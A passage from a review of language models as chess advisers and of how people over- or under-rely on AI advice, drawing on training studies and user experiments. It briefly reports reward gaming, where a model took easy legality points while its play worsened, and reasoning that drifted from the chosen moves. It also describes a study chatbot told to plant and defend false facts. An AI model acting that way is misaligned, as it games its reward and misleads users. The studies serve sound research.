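so the blunder is well above average, and training makes it more likely. An earlier scoring method, which gave separate points for legality and quality, worked even worse. The model collected the easy points for legality, and its moves became weaker than before the rewards.

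The false claims of checkmate had been nearly identical across boards, differing only in the attacking piece and its square. Kshirsagar calls their disappearance a side effect, but the scoring gave these claims the lowest possible mark, so the model was directly trained to avoid them. None of the 100 positions was checkmate, so the model may have learned to avoid the word without learning to recognise a mate. In a larger run of 1,000 positions, the best version made five false claims and 56.7% of its moves were legal.

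### Why chess training stalls

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, found a similar limit on move quality, even though their prompts listed the legal moves. They trained three small models on 19,200 puzzle positions. One version of the training rewarded only the puzzle's solution, while another used a chess network to score every move by the player's estimated chance of winning afterwards.

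The second version usually worked better, because a model that never finds the solution can still learn which of its wrong moves was least bad. But accuracy levelled off at 25% to 30%, while a chess program rated 1800 solves 66.5% of such puzzles. First training the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their answers more thorough but no more accurate.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess and that rewards alone can't supply it. They asked the untrained models to write the FEN that results from one to five moves, and every model scored 0.0%. These scores probably overstate the problem, because a single wrong character counts as failure, and Kim and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, did far better with a plain diagram than with FEN.

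*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does help if the model first learns from explanations based on engine analysis. The resulting model, C1-4B, still lost all 32 games in the Queen tests and avoided a mistake on only 43.2% of the tactical puzzles. Queen did much better with an engine's network built in and no reinforcement learning, which fits the view that chess knowledge was what had been missing.

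Rewarding a model for its moves can also make its reasoning inconsistent with them. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, compared ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. Models that had first learned to name the best move directly became the strongest players, but during reinforcement learning they began to write reasoning that was inconsistent with the move they chose. Models that had learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning stayed consistent. Rewarding only the move can therefore leave the reasoning consistent, but doesn't ensure it.

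### Effects on other tasks

Training on games sometimes improves performance on other tasks. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on the results of game searches, then tested them on games they hadn't seen, where their moves were legal in 75.1% of positions. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. At least one of the models was a base model, which had not yet learned to answer questions in the usual way, so some of the gain may come from learning to set out an answer and finish it.

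The chess model in *ChessArena* improved on a mathematics contest and a set of logic puzzles and stayed about level on other tests. Adding chess to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improved scores on one programming test but may have slightly lowered them on the mathematics contest. The earlier stage of imitation training may also have lowered scores on two other programming tests. These effects are too small and inconsistent to be a reason for or against training a model on chess.

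### Legal moves with false reasons

All four designs control only what the checker or engine examines. Suppose a chess coach gives 100 pieces of advice, 40 of which contain a false reason, and 20 of those 40 also recommend an illegal move. A player who tries an illegal move finds out at once and has cause to distrust the explanation. If the developer adds a filter that replaces only the moves, all 100 moves are legal, but the 40 false reasons remain, and 20 of them no longer come with an illegal move that would alert the player. A retry that rewrites the whole answer might remove some false reasons, but the filter wouldn't detect the rest.

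Better moves can likewise make false explanations harder to notice. Someone who wins several games with Queen's advice has good evidence that its moves are strong, and may reasonably but wrongly take this as evidence that its explanations are accurate too. Users could make the same mistake with the model that Hebbar and colleagues studied, which made false claims even when chess tools had made its verdicts on moves accurate.

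Developers can also check some of the reasons a model gives for its advice. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains models to write chess analysis in a fixed structure so that a program can test individual claims. The program checks, for example, whether the analysis considers the engine's top moves, how much of the predicted continuation matches the engine's, and how accurate the estimated chance of winning is. Such a program could catch a false claim that Black must reply with a certain move. A claim that a quiet queen move "prepares" an attack ten moves later would be harder to test, because many different continuations could make it true.

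## Studies of people who receive the advice

A false reason or an illegal move does harm only if someone acts on it. Tests of models can't measure how often that happens, so some researchers give people both right and wrong advice and record what they do with it. Most of these studies use trivia or everyday tasks, and only a few use chess.

### How researchers measure overreliance

Researchers usually give people advice that is known to be wrong and count how often they accept it. That rate alone doesn't show how often a particular model will mislead its users, because that also depends on how often the model is wrong.

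Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, therefore combine two rates for answers with confident wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is":

overreliance risk = share that people rely on × share that are wrong

If GPT-4o gives 1,000 confidently worded answers in English, about 113 of them are wrong. People rely on 66.34% of confident answers, so they would accept about 75 of the wrong ones, a risk of 7.47%. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller model and for Japanese. These are 2025 figures for models released in 2024.

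| Model and language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident answers people relied on | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 11.26% | 66.34% | 7.47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 37.98% | 66.34% | 25.20% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 14.85% | 78.91% | 11.72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Japanese | 69.64% | 78.91% | 54.95% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on its hedged answers in Japanese. The risk from its confident answers was about 1.6 times as high in Japanese, because the model's errors were 32% more common and people's reliance was 19% higher.

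The error rates come from a multiple-choice exam, but the reliance rates come from 60 hard geography questions. Participants in the geography test saw only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up themselves. They couldn't reject an absurd answer because they never saw it. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The true risk could be lower if people notice some errors, or higher if models make most of their errors on questions where people know least.

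The measure also leaves out answers with no marker of confidence. Rathi and colleagues had to prompt the models to include such markers, and they note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Chess advice such as "Nc3 develops the knight" is a plain statement, as were most of the unhedged wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected.

Nobody seems to have calculated this risk for chess commentary. Hebbar and colleagues measured how often the commentary is false, but not how often players believe it.

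### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. Participants then tried again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They kept their answers in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose more often than it fell.

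The larger experiment had 308 participants. Each answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw one prepared response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What Theta's response included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
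|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Many participants would have picked the wrong answer without Theta's advice, so the 78.2% isn't all due to the advice, and the differences between the rows are better evidence of its effect.

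Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones. Explanations also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65.3% to 27.6%.

Sources on their own made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's sources.

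Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, Theta answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident in three particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

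Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate.

### What people do before they accept an error

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance while people were still working. They gave 77 participants three tasks and a GPT-4-based chatbot that they had instructed to include certain errors and defend them if challenged.

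In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, and the chatbot recommended a wrong order. In the second, they summarised a scientific article, and the chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen using suggestions with 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. Overreliance in the ranking task was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. In the other two tasks, it was the share of planted errors left in the final text.

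A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. Liu and colleagues split these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar segments, and kept the groups that predicted overreliance in participant data held back for testing. They describe five patterns.

| Behaviour | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
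| Copying | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text | Trip |
| Reading the task | No typical pattern | Read the task carefully at the start | Article, trip |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves | Ranking |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks | Changed specific words and phrases | Article |
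| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No typical pattern | Ranking |

The link between copying and overreliance is partly a result of how overreliance was measured. A pasted paragraph contains the planted errors, so someone who pastes a lot and edits little will almost inevitably score high on overreliance. Most of the patterns appeared in only one task, and participants had just 15 minutes for each task, which may have encouraged shortcuts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a reliable detector.

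Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern. They suspected an error and asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but they asked the chatbot that had made the error, even though they also had a search engine. One participant wrote that the chatbot "convinced me". The chatbot had been instructed to defend its errors, and one without those instructions might have backed down, so the study may exaggerate how often a chatbot convinces people who doubt it. It still shows why asking a model to confirm its own advice is a poor substitute for an independent check.

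### Chess players and programmers

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested how much chess players benefit from explanations of recommended moves. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles about forks and pins, then tried five more without help. When they made a mistake in practice, a program recommended the right move. One group got only the move. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got the move with a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

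All three groups were about equally satisfied with the program. In the test, participants scored higher if they solved a puzzle quickly and in few moves. The group with useful explanations averaged 0.129, compared with 0.102 for the group with empty ones and 0.110 for the group with none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant.

This suggests that players' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation taught them anything. But the evidence is thin. The final analysis used 208 attempts by 70 people and seems to have treated attempts by the same person as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and none was false, so the study doesn't support the broader claim in its abstract that explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their correctness.

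Correct advice can also make a player's later moves worse. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which about 300 players from 55 countries played full games with occasional help from an AI. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only warned players that the moment was critical. Players who got the move chose better immediately but made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves. Players who got only the warning improved less at first but also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none, so the later mistakes evidently didn't cancel the gain.

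The researchers think that being given the move made players put in less effort, and one participant admitted to becoming lazy. Another possible reason, which *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) points out, is that an engine chooses its best move assuming equally good play afterwards, so it can lead weaker players into positions they can't handle. In that paper's tests, advice that took account of how people actually play worked better for players of low and middling skill when the amount of advice was limited. A player who gets only a warning has to find the move, and so probably understands the position that follows. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing players who made the same move with and without being told it.

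None of these experiments gave players false reasons from a language model. Researchers could adapt the design of *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) to do so. In that design, players solve 30 puzzles, ten with no advice, ten with a strategy written by a person and ten with one written by a language model. The sets of puzzles rotate between groups of players, so that no kind of advice always gets the easier puzzles. Adding false statements to some of the texts would show how often players notice them, and whether players are less likely to notice them when the suggested move is good.

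In an earlier study, Kabir and colleagues (2024) showed programmers ChatGPT's answers to questions from the forum Stack Overflow. The programmers overlooked many of the errors in them, and some preferred ChatGPT's answers because they were thorough and well written. ChatGPT has changed so much since then that the study is mainly of historical interest.

### Whether explanations make checking cheaper

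Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people use AI advice well only when they make the advice easier to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues make a similar argument in terms of costs and benefits, which they tested by having people solve mazes with simulated AI advice. In a simple version of the argument, a person checks advice when

p · d · L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the effort of checking.

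An adviser who recommends Kf2 in the pinned-knight position might explain that it "improves White's position", which gives the player nothing to check. If the adviser instead explains that the move "takes the king off the rook's file", the player can confirm this with a glance at the board, so c is close to zero. The useful explanations in the study by Shymanski and colleagues were of this second kind.

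Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, apply this reasoning to the experiment with Theta. They suggest that sources helped by making answers easier to check, while explanations may have made an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. In the formula, such an explanation lowers p but doesn't change c, so people check less.

The self-contradictory explanations are harder to account for with this argument. Most people accepted the Brazil answer, although they could have checked it by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph. Evidently, people can accept a wrong answer that is easy to check if they don't suspect that anything is wrong.

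Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between skepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone can be suspicious and not check, or check and miss the error. All 18 studies listed in their review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when an intervention fails, it is often unclear whether people didn't suspect an error, suspected one but didn't check, or checked badly.

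It is also too strong to claim that explanations help *only* by making checking cheaper. They can raise overall accuracy just by persuading people to accept more advice from a model that is usually right. Let a be the share of Theta's answers that are right. By the rates in the experiment, people would do better with explanations than with bare answers if

78.2a + 17.2(1 − a) > 67.2a + 21.8(1 − a)

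which is true whenever a is above about 0.29. For almost any model worth consulting, then, the explanations would have helped on average while making each wrong answer more dangerous. Developers who look only at average accuracy would miss that second effect.

### Do people use a checker when they have one?

People often don't check the sources they are given. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, although four of their eight questions came with links. Only 45 clicked at least one source on each of those four questions. In the study of 16 people, where a researcher watched over a video call, participants checked sources in about 64% of the cases where they could.

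Opening a source was associated with better answers, but most people who did so still missed the right answer when Theta was wrong. They gave it 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources and did not open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Careful people may be more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly, so the links may have helped less than these figures suggest.

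Not clicking was also a reasonable choice in this experiment. Every participant received $3.75, so an extra minute of checking only lowered their hourly pay, and L in the formula was close to zero. People who ask about their own medication or savings have much more to lose, and the experiment can't show how often they would check.

A source is also a weaker tool than the checkers used in chess or code, because a reader has to find the relevant passage and interpret it. None of these studies gave people an exact checker and let them decide whether to use it on a language model's advice. This experiment would be easy to run with chess moves.

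It may be better not to rely on users to decide when to check the advice. The puzzle program in the study by Shymanski and colleagues highlighted every legal move of a selected piece, so players could avoid illegal moves without suspecting an error. A programmer who tries to install a package that a model invented gets an error message, unless an attacker has registered the name.

Many companies rely on a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues find only weak and mixed evidence that such warnings work. In one study they review, medical students who saw the warning took a chatbot's diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't see it. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, since it improved both error detection and reliance in a study of three kinds of task. An AI chess coach, for example, might carry a warning that its comments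 are least reliable several moves into a line.

### When people reject good advice

The opposite mistake is underreliance, or rejecting correct advice. Chess players are prone to it, at least when the advice comes from another person. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to judge the size of one side's advantage in a position, choosing from four options. The players then saw another player's answers and could change their own. The advisers were an International Master, who was right 75% of the time, and a casual player, who was right 15% of the time.

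About half of the players who disagreed with the adviser kept their own answer, even when they knew the adviser was far stronger than they were. The strong adviser's answers raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points among both the weaker and the stronger half of the players. If players had followed the advice whenever it was likely to help, the weaker half would have gained 30.0 points and the stronger half 22.0. Players earned $10 if one randomly chosen answer was correct.

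The players were right to ignore most of the casual player's advice. But when they didn't know which adviser they had, they couldn't tell good advice from bad. Chatbot users are often in a similar position, because a chatbot's tone is much the same whether it is right or wrong.

People also reject correct advice from AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. That makes their judgement look worse than useless, but there was much more correct advice to override. Participants handled the advice appropriately in about 64% of trials on average. If the four groups in the experiment were equal in size, the AI must have been right in about 75% of trials:

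64 − 9.7 + 20.8 ≈ 75

People therefore overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They could partly tell the two apart, but they would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time. Adding explanations and more detailed advice made people follow the AI more often but did not help them spot its errors. Explanations had a similar effect in the Theta experiment.

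The chess players tended to keep their own answers, while most people in the trivia studies accepted what they were told. Prior knowledge may explain the difference, since chess players have training and opinions of their own, and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that few people could answer. The order may also matter, because the chess players committed to an answer before they saw the advice and the people who used Theta did not. A beginner who asks a chatbot for a move is more like the Theta users, and a strong club player is more like the chess players in the research.

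Reducing overreliance by making people trust AI less in general is risky, because people also reject correct answers. At the rates in the Theta experiment, people who saw explanations from a model that is right 90% of the time would get about 72% of the questions right, compared with 90% if they agreed with everything. This is a rough extrapolation, since Theta was right only half the time and the questions were unusually misleading. But it shows that with a very accurate model, rejecting right answers can do more harm than accepting wrong ones, as long as all errors are equally serious. In medicine or law, however, accepting one wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting many right ones.

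### From the laboratory to medicine, law and money

Laboratory tasks differ from serious decisions in ways that have opposite effects on how much people check advice. Higher stakes give people more reason to check, but checking a diagnosis or an investment takes more time and knowledge than checking a trivia answer, and the result may not be clear for years.

The medical evidence suggests that a model's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to how well people will do with it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and others in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources. The models' errors can't explain the gap between the participants and the models alone, so much of it must have arisen in the conversation,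 for instance if people left out symptoms or didn't follow the right suggestion.

Professional knowledge gives people some protection against wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. The two groups did about equally well without AI, so the tutors seem to have been better at resisting bad advice. When the AI added written reasoning to its wrong label, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the online workers.

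Experts may also ignore good advice. Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* suggests that the benefits of AI in routine writing may not extend to medicine or engineering, where people may trust their own expertise more than any advice. Bouacida and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists often made poor use of uncertain advice. Tournament players are a better comparison for these professionals than people answering trivia, though the players in Lebanon received advice from humans, who gave no reasons for it.

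Lawyers do not always check citations from an AI, although looking one up is quick and their reputations depend on getting it right. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. These cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the lawyers who found the false citation before filing.

There is less direct evidence about money. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, people used either a language model or ordinary search to choose between cars. Those who used the model were more satisfied, even when its errors had made their decisions less accurate. Bouacida and colleagues mention a study of entrepreneurs in Kenya in which advice helped those whose businesses were doing well and hurt those who were struggling, so average results can hide harm to the people who most need help.

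When a chatbot speaks for an organisation, customers may assume that the organisation stands behind its answers. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of how customers, patients or employees treat such chatbots in real settings. They found no studies that compared different topics within one experiment, so it is still unknown whether people check a chatbot's answer about a drug more carefully than its answer about a hotel.
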